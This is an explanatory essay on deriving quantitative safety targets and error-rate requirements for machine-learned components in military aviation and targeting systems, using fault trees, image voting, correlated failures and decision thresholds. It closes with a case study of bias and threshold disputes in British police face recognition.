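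Sometimes the technology cannot meet the target. A single-engined aircraft loses all thrust between once in a million and once in 100,000 flight hours. At best, that uses up the entire allowance for a purpose-built military aircraft, and at worst it exceeds the allowance tenfold. The ministry still keeps the target, but the programme can show that losing thrust is catastrophic only in certain phases of flight, switch to two engines, or list the failure in the contract as a special condition with its own probability. Special conditions need a technical justification and may make up no more than a tenth of the catastrophic failure conditions. Listing exceptions this way would also be sensible for learned components that miss the target, because everyone who later signs for the aircraft can see the exception and its rate.

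A rate per hour also doesn't show how many aircraft a force will lose. The ministry therefore recommends a second method, which sets the limit from the total hours the fleet will fly. In its simplest form, the limit is one divided by that total, so the expected number of catastrophic losses over the fleet's life is one. The ministry's example has 300 combat aircraft flying 12,000 hours each, or 3.6 million hours in all. Two special conditions raise the expected losses to about two, giving a limit of roughly 5.5 in 10 million per hour. At that rate, the ministry can be about 98% sure of losing no more than five aircraft. At the traditional limit of one in a million per hour, that number rises to eight. For small fleets, the formula gives a looser limit than the traditional one, so the ministry keeps the traditional limit.

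None of these limits was meant for a machine-learned pilot or a weapon that chooses targets. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, the airworthiness standard for fixed-wing drones between 150 and 20,000 kg, does not cover the release of weapons or any flight in which the crew cannot predict what the drone will do. *Certified Category UAS*, from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), notes that the third edition has the same gaps and that around 2021 it still had no proven safety record. DASA accepts the standard with supplements, assuming that the design and its use are not excessively novel. A frozen model is deterministic, but the crew may still be unable to predict its output. A drone flown by such a model may well fall outside the standard, and its developers would then have to justify their target failure rate separately.

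### Working out a limit from the people below

The number of people a crash could kill gives a more direct route to a target. In this illustrative example, an authority tolerates one death on the ground per million flight hours, and a crash kills everyone within 100 square metres. The calculation is:

allowed crashes per hour = tolerated deaths per hour ÷ (area endangered × people per unit area)

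A hundred square metres is 0.0001 square kilometres. Over farmland with 50 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.005 people on average, so one crash in 200 causes a death. To stay within 0.000001 deaths per hour, the drone can crash at most 0.000001 ÷ 0.005 = 0.0002 times per hour, or twice in 10,000 hours. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same area contains half a person on average, so the limit for the same software is a hundred times stricter, at two crashes in a million hours.

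An authority can also start with a drone's crash rate and calculate the population density it may fly over. A drone that crashes once in 10,000 hours meets the limit wherever there are no more than 100 people per square kilometre. The Italian Ministry of Defence takes this approach with drones that miss their limits in the earlier table, capping the average population density of the areas they may fly over. Drones that meet their limits have no density restriction. The ministry advises against specifying rates above fixed maximums, such as one in 100,000 for a drone between 150 and 5,670 kg. It also recommends estimating the effect of a cap early, because a drone that is barred from flying over towns may be of little use to the forces that ordered it.

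The limit depends heavily on the area a crash endangers and the population density assumed. If a small drone endangers only one square metre, the limit over the city relaxes to two crashes in 10,000 hours. But using average density can make the limit too loose. A police drone watching a demonstration may have one person per square metre below it, so a crash that endangers 100 square metres would kill 100 people. The limit then becomes one crash in 100 million hours, which in practice bans that drone from flying over crowds. This result is probably more useful to a police force, because its drones are sent where people gather.

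A limit per flight hour does not cap the risk to any one person. A drone that circles over a village of 100 people all year flies 8,760 hours. At one death per million flight hours, each villager has about a one in 11,000 chance of being killed that year. An authority that finds this risk too high needs a separate limit on the yearly risk to an individual.

### Four ways to justify a target

An absolute limit, like those in aviation, is the simplest basis for a target rate. Setting one requires deciding how much harm is tolerable and what unit to measure it in. Safety standards often derive their limits from the idea that a machine should add almost nothing to the death rate people already face, so these limits are very low. The advantage of an absolute limit is that it can rule a system out altogether, however much its developers have spent. But it is misleading to reuse a limit without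 the assumptions behind it, such as an airliner having 100 failure conditions.

Civil government has nothing so exact. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), project teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The lowest likelihood score covers everything under 5%, so one chance in 25 and one in a billion score the same. The scale also does not specify whether the chance is per use, per month or over the life of the project. A catastrophic outcome with the lowest likelihood scores 5, the same as a negligible outcome that is almost certain. Teams compare the results with the department's risk appetite, which its board should ideally approve. The scale may be good enough to sort the risks of an AI office assistant, but a border or police system that can do serious harm needs a target rate as well.

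The second basis is the performance of a trained person. *Measuring Reliability*, a guidance card for British defence teams produced with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, states that AI replacing people or established systems must be at least as reliable as they are. It adds that combat may require a much higher standard than training, but gives no figures. The principle is easy to defend because an organisation that already accepts a person's errors can hardly object to the same number from a machine.

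Often, though, nobody has measured the person's error rate. If an analyst checks 100 images of vehicles and gets three wrong, the measured error rate is 3%, but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the programme sets its target at one end of that range and the true rate is at the other, the target will be more than ten times too strict or too lenient. The result also depends on whether the analyst was rested, had a colleague to consult, and saw the same quality of video as in the field, so a developer who compares a model with a tired analyst working alone will get an easier target.

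An AI aid can have a lower error rate than a human analyst and still do more harm, because it handles more cases. An analyst who checks 50 vehicles in a shift and gets 2% wrong makes one mistake, while an aid that marks 600 vehicles and gets 1% wrong makes six. If the programme aims to do no more harm than before, it must compare mistakes per shift or per operation as well as per vehicle. For some functions, no comparison is possible because neither a person nor an older machine has ever done the job.

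A third basis is net benefit, meaning whether people are better off with an imperfect system than without it. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a warning against a low-risk operator error that nobody had previously thought worth addressing. Even if the warning often fails to appear, it may be better than none, so the target can be far less demanding than for ordinary safety functions. This argument can be strong in military use, because holding back a mine detector that misses one mine in ten may leave soldiers with a worse detector or none.

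The calculation has to include how people's behaviour changes once they have the system. In another illustrative case, drivers meet 100 obstacles and notice 80 of them unaided. A warning system that catches 60% of the rest reduces the misses from 20 to 8. But if drivers come to rely on it and notice only 50 themselves, the system catches 30 of the remaining 50 and they miss 20, as many as before. A trial that tested the warning system without drivers would have shown a clear benefit.

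Net benefit can also hide who is harmed. A targeting aid may save ten soldiers and kill two civilians who would otherwise have lived, for a net gain of eight lives. Few people would think that gain alone justified using it. A programme that sets its target rate by net benefit should at least count the two groups separately.

The fourth basis is the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It usually divides risk into three bands. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, and risk below a lower limit needs little further work. Between the two limits, the organisation must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next step is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The Italian Ministry of Defence also recommends this technique and credits it to the British Ministry of Defence.

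The farmland drone shows how the duty works. At two crashes per 10,000 flight hours, the fleet would have 200 crashes and one expected death over a million hours. Fitting a second navigation sensor to every drone would halve both. Suppose the authority values a prevented death at £2 million and treats a cost as grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit. Preventing half a death is then worth £1 million, so the authority must accept a net cost of up to £3 million. If each drone costs £30,000, the 100 drones saved are worth another £3 million, and the authority should fit the sensors if the total cost is no more than £6 million. These figures are invented, and real programmes have to find their own. The value of a life and the factor of three are judgements, and they can determine whether the sensors should be bought.

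Developers of learned models can estimate the cost of another month of data collection, but they seldom know beforehand how many errors it will remove. What is practicable also changes quickly, so a justification written when a model was approved may not hold two years later.

Doing everything practicable is not always enough, either. A sign detector that misses one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous for a car that relies on it alone. This is why ALARP has an upper limit on risk, and why Kläs and colleagues pair it with a numerical target that the system must meet separately. That seems the right way to combine the four. Measured human performance or net benefit can help an authority set the upper limit, and the duty to keep reducing risk then applies to systems that already meet it. Without the limit, a system could be accepted because its developers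 tried hard, even if it was still too dangerous.

### Can there be a rate for attacking the wrong target?

Aviation's targets cover crashes, but a weapon that flies without fault can still hit the wrong target, such as a bus. DASA recognises that poor targeting endangers the public near the target, and requires designers of armed drones to consider causes of poor targeting such as lost data links and low-integrity satellite navigation. Neither DASA nor the US directive on autonomous weapons prescribes a rate. The directive calls only for designers to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

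People who want a numerical limit have a practical case. Every weapon that selects or recommends targets will make some mistakes, whether or not anyone sets a limit. If the authority doesn't set one, the developers in effect do so when they decide that the model is finished. System safety already requires an estimate of how likely the weapon is to strike a friendly vehicle by accident, and it would be odd to set a limit for one's own troops but none for civilians. Critics who consider autonomous weapons too unreliable to use must also have some idea of what would be reliable enough.

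Those critics argue that such weapons may mistakenly attack civilians, or combatants who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. Nathan Wood (2024) replies that the critics are judging the weapon alone, when they should judge it within the institutions and operations in which people use it.

A calculation supports this. Suppose that an aid correctly marks 90% of enemy tanks and wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 1,000. In a desert with as many civilian vehicles as tanks, about one mark in 900 is wrong. On a road with 1,000 civilian vehicles for every tank, more than half of the marks are wrong. No single error rate for the aid suits both places, just as no single crash rate suits both farmland and a city. Wood's point still leaves a need for a number, but for the operation rather than the weapon. The commander's choices about place, time and checking affect that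 number, and it is much harder to measure. If nobody has examined which errors the wider system catches, people may also use "the wider system" to excuse a poor weapon.

The case against setting a target rate comes from the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most states but not the United States, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to call off the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties apply to each attack and to the people responsible for it. An error rate of one in a million attacks does not excuse a commander who had reason to think that this target was a school. A commander who took every feasible precaution may have acted lawfully even if the target turned out to be a civilian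 lorry. A rate of wrongful attacks cannot settle either case, because it is an average over many attacks.

A target rate is also open to a moral objection, because approving one wrongful attack in 10,000 can look like permission to kill a certain number of civilians. Safety engineers would answer that a limit on airliner crashes is not permission to crash airliners. The comparison is imperfect, because airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from flying, while civilians in a war zone have not agreed to the risk.

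Still, the legal duties are hard to carry out without error rates. A commander cannot estimate the expected harm to civilians without knowing how often the weapon mistakes them for soldiers in conditions like those of the planned attack. The same protocol prohibits attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so some level of inaccuracy must be too high, even if no treaty specifies that level. The duty to take feasible precautions resembles the duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, in that neither sets a fixed number and both become stricter as better methods appear.

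An authority can therefore defensibly set a maximum failure rate for the weapons it fields, for stated kinds of terrain and civilian traffic. The commander still has to judge each attack, even when the weapon meets that limit. Whether testing can show that a weapon stays under the limit is a separate problem, which gets harder as the limit gets lower.

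## Turning the system's target into a requirement on the model

A target for a whole aircraft or weapon limits the rate of an event, such as missing alerts per flight hour, while developers count a model's mistakes on single images. To work out how good the model has to be, engineers divide the system's target among its parts and then determine which combination of model errors would make the learned part fail.

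### Dividing the target with a fault tree

The branches of a fault tree meet at gates. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen together to cause the event, and their probabilities multiply if the failures are independent.

Suppose an alert is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours, and either the camera or the model can make it fail. Each could get half of that allowance, or the model could get nine tenths if the camera is very reliable. If instead the alert fails only when two independent detectors both fail, each detector is allowed to fail about once in 32 hours.

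The tree therefore allows many allocations. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, recommend trying several until one is practical, and retraining the model if it falls short. Their example, partly funded by the UK Ministry of Defence, is an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables. They traced how a misclassified object could bring the vehicle too close to the equipment it was inspecting, but put no number at the top of the tree. They wanted to base that number on the performance of human divers and remote operators, for which records may not exist.

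### From one alert to twelve images

Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, derived a requirement for a single image from the hazard posed by the whole system. The example, adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), is a camera system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each image, other software combines the network's outputs, and a controller alerts the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out. The pilots are still responsible for spotting signs, so the alert matters mainly when they are distracted. A faulty alert therefore counts as a minor hazard, which civil aviation allows once in 1,000 flight hours.

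The top event in the fault tree is a malfunction of the alert. Random hardware failures, a fault in the cockpit warning system or a fault in the controller can cause it. The controller can go wrong because the learned component has given it a wrong answer. Fault trees conventionally leave out mistakes in ordinary software, but Pai includes the learned component because it can have a failure probability.

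The learned component is allowed 4 failures in 10,000 flights. At the assumed four hours per flight, that is one failure in 10,000 flight hours, a tenth of the allowance for the whole hazard. An average flight passes two no-entry signs, so the limit per sign is half the limit per flight, or 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations, counting one sign per operation.

The component must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, on an aircraft taxiing at up to 30 knots. At that speed the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The component processes 12 images in that time, roughly ten a second. It confirms the sign if the model finds it in any six or more of them, so it misses the sign if the model misses it in seven or more.

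If *p* is the probability of missing the sign in one image, and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign altogether:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(12 − k), summed from k = 7 to k = 12

Here k is the number of missed images, and C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. For a model that misses 10% of images, the first term is 792 × 0.1^7 × 0.9^5, or about 0.000047. The remaining terms bring the total to 0.00005, so the component misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of the maximum allowed. The component reaches that maximum when the model misses 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10%, which leaves some margin.

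The acceptable miss rate depends heavily on how many hits the component needs. By the same formula, the model could miss about 17% of images if the component needed five hits, but only about 8% if it needed seven. Dmitriev and colleagues used the Poisson distribution and chose five hits with a miss rate of up to 19%. With those values, the binomial formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

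Voting over repeated images thus turns a strict target for the system into a modest requirement on the model. Many existing detectors could plausibly find a sign in nine images out of ten. But the formula seems too generous. It implies that if the model missed 2% of images, the component would miss fewer than one sign in a billion, which is the rate civil aviation requires for catastrophic failures. Few engineers would trust an airliner to a network that misses one image in 50, even with voting.

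### When the images fail together

The weak point is the assumption that errors in the images are independent. The images arrive about a tenth of a second apart, and the aircraft moves at most a metre and a half between consecutive images. If the sign is faded or the sun is low behind it, all 12 images have the same problem.

A small change to the example shows how much this matters. The model still misses 10% of images overall, but in a share *s* of encounters all 12 images share one fate: the model misses all of them with a probability of 10%, and otherwise finds the sign in all of them. In the remaining encounters the images are independent, as before. The probability of missing a sign is then:

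P(sign missed) = s × 0.1 + (1 − s) × 0.00005

| Encounters in which all images share one fate | Signs missed per 100,000 | Compared with the limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | A quarter |
| 0.15% | 20 | At the limit |
| 1% | 105 | 5 times |
| 10% | About 1,000 | 50 times |
| All | 10,000 | 500 times |

The component misses its target if more than about 0.15% of encounters, or one in about 6,700, involve a sign that the model can never recognise. The miss rate per image is 10% in every row of the table, so a test on separate, shuffled images could not distinguish between the rows.

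These figures are invented, but studies of object detectors suggest that shared failures are common. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, say it is unrealistic to treat successive errors as independent when a complex detector runs many times a second. They describe a car that a laser-based detector had followed for some time and then missed for three steps in a row, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light. A tracker that assumed an independent 5% chance of a miss at each step would have lowered its estimate of the probability that the car was there from 99.9% to 11%. A tracker that allowed for persistent misses would have estimated 87.5%. When they built persistence into a tracker, it performed better with all three detectors they tested.

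Some misses last for only one image. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with objects that a detector finds in the images just before and after but not in the one between. Voting corrects these misses but doesn't help when the model cannot recognise a sign, so developers need to know how many of their model's errors are of each kind.

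Pai concedes that the images are not independent but gives two reasons for assuming they are. The first is that the formula is used only to write the requirements, which testers must check using realistic sequences of related images. The second is that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so the requirements are the minimum needed and meet the target "by construction".

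The first defence is sound as long as testers check the limit on the whole component, 2 missed signs in 10,000, and not just the 10% limit on the model. As the table shows, a model can meet the 10% limit while the component misses too many signs. The other defence is weaker. Consistent failure is worse than random failure, so a requirement derived from random failure cannot guard against it, and the construction holds only if the images are independent. It seems best to treat the 10% limit as a condition for considering a model, and the component's limit as the actual requirement. That makes testing much more expensive, because testers have to count approaches to signs instead of images.

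The derivation also explicitly assumes that the camera works normally, that the data arrive intact and in order, and that nothing near the runway resembles a no-entry sign. It further assumes that the mix of inputs stays stable over the period the failure rate covers.

### Allowing for misuse and bad data

Kläs and colleagues make allowances for several things that Pai's derivation leaves out. They take the component's limit as given, perhaps from a fault tree, and ask what miss rate a test may show if the component is sometimes used in the wrong place and some of the test labels are wrong. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, put the whole method into one formula, given here in simpler notation:

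m(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g) + w(1 − o) ≤ target

In this formula, *m* is the highest miss rate consistent with the test results at the chosen confidence level. The variable *o* is the share of use outside the approved conditions, and *g* is the share of that use the component detects. The variable *d* is the share of the model's dangerous misses that the component flags as doubtful, and *w* is the share of test labels that are wrong.

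For the stop-sign detector, with its limit of 0.2%, the permitted miss rate changes as each allowance comes in.

| Allowance added | Highest permitted miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of use falls outside the approved conditions | 0.15% |
| The component flags 30% of dangerous misses | 0.21% |
| A location check detects about half of the outside use | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

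The method gives credit sparingly. In the example, the component flags 85 of about 200 dangerous misses, or 43%, but Kläs and colleagues claim only 30% because the sample is small. They give no credit to statistical tools that look for unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of such inputs. They treat satellite position differently because it shows fairly reliably whether the car has left Germany.

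The figure in the last row comes from the original paper, which lets the component's warnings offset the misses hidden by wrong labels. The formula above leaves out this offset and gives about 0.11%. This stricter figure is easier to defend, because the warnings may well fail on images that even the human labellers got wrong.

Kläs and colleagues do not rely on voting, which is one reason their model must be far more accurate per image than Pai's. The two methods address different questions, and a programme could use both, but doing so could put the no-entry sign detector over its limit. If 0.05% of its encounters fell outside the approved conditions, and each counted as a missed sign, the component would miss 5 signs in 10,000. That would be two and a half times its limit, even if the model made no mistakes under approved conditions.

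### Common mistakes

Developers often report a model's average accuracy when the requirement concerns one kind of error. If one taxiing image in a hundred contains a no-entry sign, a model that never reports a sign is 99% accurate even though it misses every sign. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, avoid this problem by working back from a crash to the errors that could cause it. Their example is an automated car approaching a stopped vehicle. They calculated that the detector would have to miss that vehicle in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55, before an interruption in braking could cause a collision. So they counted only misses of the vehicle directly ahead. Like Pai, they used a binomial formula, and they acknowledge that it is unreliable for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car in one frame is likely to miss it in later frames.

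An average over day and night can mislead, as it did for the border camera. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the runway's centre line. Even when its training data covered all conditions, its squared error was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. The average across the four conditions is about 6.4, less than half the error at night.

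Another mistake is to allocate the whole allowed failure rate to missed signs. Pai's fault tree includes false alerts, but the derivation considers only taxiing past real signs, and Pai admits that this makes the requirements too optimistic. Suppose the model wrongly reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none. If the images are independent, a group of 12 will contain six or more false detections about once in 90,000 groups. Ten minutes of taxiing at ten images a second contains 500 groups, so about one taxi operation in 180 would produce a false alert, which is almost 28 times the rate allowed for the component.

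If missed signs and false alerts each got half the budget, the permitted miss rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 11%, but the model could wrongly report a sign in no more than about 2.5% of the images without one. False alerts therefore set the harder requirement in this example, and a derivation that ignored them would leave it out. Assuming independent errors again makes the result too optimistic, because an object that looks like a sign will cause false alerts in image after image.

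The most serious mistake is to divide a target among parts that fail together. The runway system that Paul and colleagues describe has three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feeding a separate channel that contains a neural network. A failure of the whole system could be catastrophic. If each channel fails once in 1,000 landings and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion landings. But if one in a hundred of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, all three fail together about once in 100,000 landings, 10,000 times as often.

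Darkness is an obvious candidate for a shared cause of failure, because the network makes errors at night and darkness affects all three cameras at once. Three different networks would still share gaps in their training data if developers trained them on the same images. Engineers should therefore enter shared causes separately near the top of the fault tree, with their own probability, and divide only the rest of the target among the channels.

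## Setting the decision threshold when both kinds of error do harm

The no-entry sign detector had to meet one limit on missed signs and another on false alerts, and its developers could always meet either limit by giving up on the other. A detector typically gives each input a score and raises an alert when the score passes a decision threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed signs but increases false alerts, and raising it does the opposite. One trained model therefore has a different pair of error rates at every threshold, and neither rate means much without the threshold.

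### When targets are rare

Suppose a drone films 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. Its detector finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. That gives 19 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so only one alert in six is right. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = b·t ÷ (b·t + (1 − b)·f)

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of vehicles that are launchers), *t* is the share of launchers found, and *f* is the false positive rate. The base rate in this example is 0.2%, so even a small false positive rate on the other 9,980 vehicles can produce far more false alerts than true ones. The targeting aid described earlier was mostly wrong on a busy road for the same reason.

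For nine alerts in ten to be right, the detector could raise only about two false alerts for its 19 true ones, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 2 in 10,000. A much better detector might achieve that. Engineers can also achieve it by raising the threshold on the detector they have, but it will then miss more launchers. The illustrative figures below assume that the detector's scores for launchers and for other vehicles follow bell curves of equal width.

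| Threshold | Launchers found | Launchers missed | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 19.8 | 0.2 | 499 | 4% |
| Low | 19 | 1 | 100 | 16% |
| High | 16.2 | 3.8 | 10 | 62% |
| Very high | 12.7 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 90% |

### What each error costs

Which row is best depends on how much harm each error does. Let *p* be the probability that a given vehicle is a launcher. Acting on the alert risks the cost of a false positive, with probability 1 − p. Ignoring it risks the cost of a false negative, with probability p. Acting does less expected harm when:

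p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a launcher is nine times as harmful as a false alert, the system should act on anything with a probability of being a launcher above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Counting a false alert as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, the total harm for the four rows of the table is about 501, 109, 44 and 67 units, so the "high" threshold does the least harm.

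If a false alert is nine times as harmful as a miss, the cut-off rises to 90%. This cut-off applies to the least certain alert that the system accepts. In the bottom row, 90% of alerts are right overall, but many are individually much less than 90% likely to be right. The harm from the 1.4 false alerts cancels out the benefit of finding 12.7 launchers, so this setting is no better than switching the detector off. A stricter threshold would be better, although it would find only about nine of the 20 launchers.

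The harm done by each kind of error also depends on what an alert triggers. If it only sends a second drone to look closer, a false alert wastes some fuel, and a threshold of 2% may be sensible. If it leads to a strike, the threshold has to be far higher. One model can serve both purposes with two thresholds, whereas a single threshold would give too few second looks or too many strikes. Weighing these harms does not release a commander from the legal duty to verify each target.

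People can also use the rule to work out the ratio of harms that an existing threshold implies. An authority that acts at a 2% probability is treating a miss as 49 times as harmful as a false alert, whether or not anyone has said so. Calculating this ratio is a good way to start a debate about a threshold that engineers chose by intuition.

All this assumes that the model's scores are well calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the vehicles it scores at 0.9 are launchers. Scores often aren't, and a change in the base rate can make a well-calibrated model miscalibrated. If half the vehicles in the training data were launchers, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1. In the field, other vehicles outnumber launchers by 499 to 1, so the odds fall to 19 to 499 and the probability is under 4%. Engineers can correct the scores with this calculation if only the base rate has changed. If the launchers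 also look different, because of new camouflage or a new camera, the engineers need new labelled images.

### Live face recognition in Britain

British police use of face recognition shows how a government has set such thresholds. The software compares a face with a list of stored images and returns those whose similarity score passes the threshold. Its false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not on the list that still return a match. NIST (2021), the US standards institute that tests such software, writes this rate as a function of the threshold and the number of people on the list. A longer list raises the rate because each extra image is another chance of a coincidental match.

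The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested NEC's NeoFace software for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, which used it to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The software scores each comparison from zero to one. According to Computer Weekly, the laboratory found that at a threshold of 0.6 the software would wrongly match one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 images, and one in 60,000 when it held 1,000. If false matches kept rising in proportion to the size of the list, a list of 19 million images would produce about one for every three searches at the same threshold. This is only an illustration, but it suggests why a threshold that suits a street camera may not suit a national database.

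NEC's default threshold was 0.6, and ID Tech reported that the Met used it for live recognition. The laboratory supported this threshold on grounds of equal treatment. At 0.58 and below, the software wrongly matched Black people significantly more often than others. Biometric Update reported that between 0.60 and 0.62, with a list of 178,000 images, the software made eight false matches and the laboratory found no statistically significant bias. At 0.64 and above, it made no false matches.

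Eight errors are too few to show whether error rates differ between groups. If two groups were the same size and one had a true error rate four times the other's, a standard significance test would detect the difference only if all eight errors fell in one group, which would happen about one time in six. ID Tech concluded that a threshold of 0.64 completely eliminates the possibility of bias, but a test with no false matches cannot show that, and at a higher threshold the system might still miss people from some groups more often than others. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system".

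Two London trials of face recognition show how much the base rate matters. Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million people and raised one false alert, according to a Met press release. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the Met had not released the full evaluation. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reported that the pilot led to 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, described a trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces and also produced one false match, but led to no arrests directly from face recognition. The false match rates were about equal, but only the Croydon pilot had such arrests to weigh against its error.

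The error rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, which is about one error per 153,000 faces scanned, or one for every 14 arrests. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

### The dispute over the national database

Police also search old images. An operator uploads a picture from a security camera or phone, and Cognitec's software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a second test by the National Physical Laboratory. At the setting police used, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the database.

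The same summary acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups in its results. A news story in the AI Incident Database quoted the laboratory's false positive rates at one of the lower settings.

| Group | Searches returning a wrong person |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
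| Black women | 9.9% |

An overall rate would hide nearly all of this. If 85% of the people searched for were white, 8% Asian and 7% Black, the average would be about 0.7%, which a police chief might reasonably find satisfactory. Yet a search for a Black woman would be about 13 times as likely as the average to return the wrong person. The 5.5% rate for Black people is also a poor guide, since it combines 0.4% for men with nearly 10% for women. As with the border camera, the average depends on the mix of searches, so a small group can have a very high error rate without changing the average much.

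Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to trace what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

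At 25,000 searches a month, the stricter threshold would have removed possible matches from about 10,500 of them. The council needed to know how many of those would have led to the right person, but the published accounts do not include that number. If it was one in 100, the police would have lost about 105 correct identifications a month, and officers would have been spared thousands of wrong candidates. If it was one in three, the complaint was serious. The 56% and 14% figures include both correct and incorrect possible matches, so the fall between them does not measure how many criminals the police would have missed.

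Many of the lost matches may have been worthless, judging by results from Scotland. Police Scotland searched the database with 3,813 images in 2023–24, and almost 98% of searches produced no match or lead, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. But Police Scotland may count leads differently from other forces, and it may have used poorer images.

The harm from false matches is just as hard to measure. Wilding and Boffey found that by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Met's use of face recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

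A lenient threshold can be justified. If a trained operator reliably discards false matches, each one takes a few minutes, and the rule for weighing the two errors favours a low threshold. The decision was weak because the police forces that wanted more leads judged the harm to people who had no say and who mostly came from the groups with the highest error rates. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, was not in a position to object. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that the office had only just heard of the bias despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Home Office ministers had known since October 2024, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*.

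Responsibility was also split. The Home Office paid for the test, the chiefs' council moved the threshold, and each force answered for the result. In another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025), the policing minister described the Home Office as the system's provider and the forces as its users, who had to satisfy themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality.

Upgrading the software was an alternative to moving the threshold. The database was running version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, while version 5.9 was available in 2025. Biometric Update reported that newer versions had greatly reduced the error rate for the worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better model can reduce both. A better model may still leave a wide gap between groups. *Facial recognition technology*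 (2026), a post by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites research finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50.

Separate thresholds for each group could in principle equalise the error rates, but the operator would first have to decide which group a blurred face belonged to, and police would be openly applying a different standard by race and sex. A single threshold strict enough for the worst-served group avoids both problems but causes more missed matches for everyone else.

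### Where the British case stood in late 2026

The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test stated that the new software can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between groups. Officials had expected it to be in use in 2026, but by November the Home Office was promising it to police forces from 2027.

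Police meanwhile kept using the old system. They ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to figures that CaraComp attributes to the police inspectorate. The count is consistent with the Home Office's figure of 25,000 a month. If the percentage is right and comparable with the earlier ones, police were still using a lenient threshold, since 14% of searches returned a possible match under the strict one. The Home Office and the chiefs' council had refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use.

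The inspectorate's November 2026 report found that the bias remained and that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. A false match does more harm when investigators make this mistake, so under the cost rule the threshold should be higher than one chosen on the assumption that they review matches carefully.

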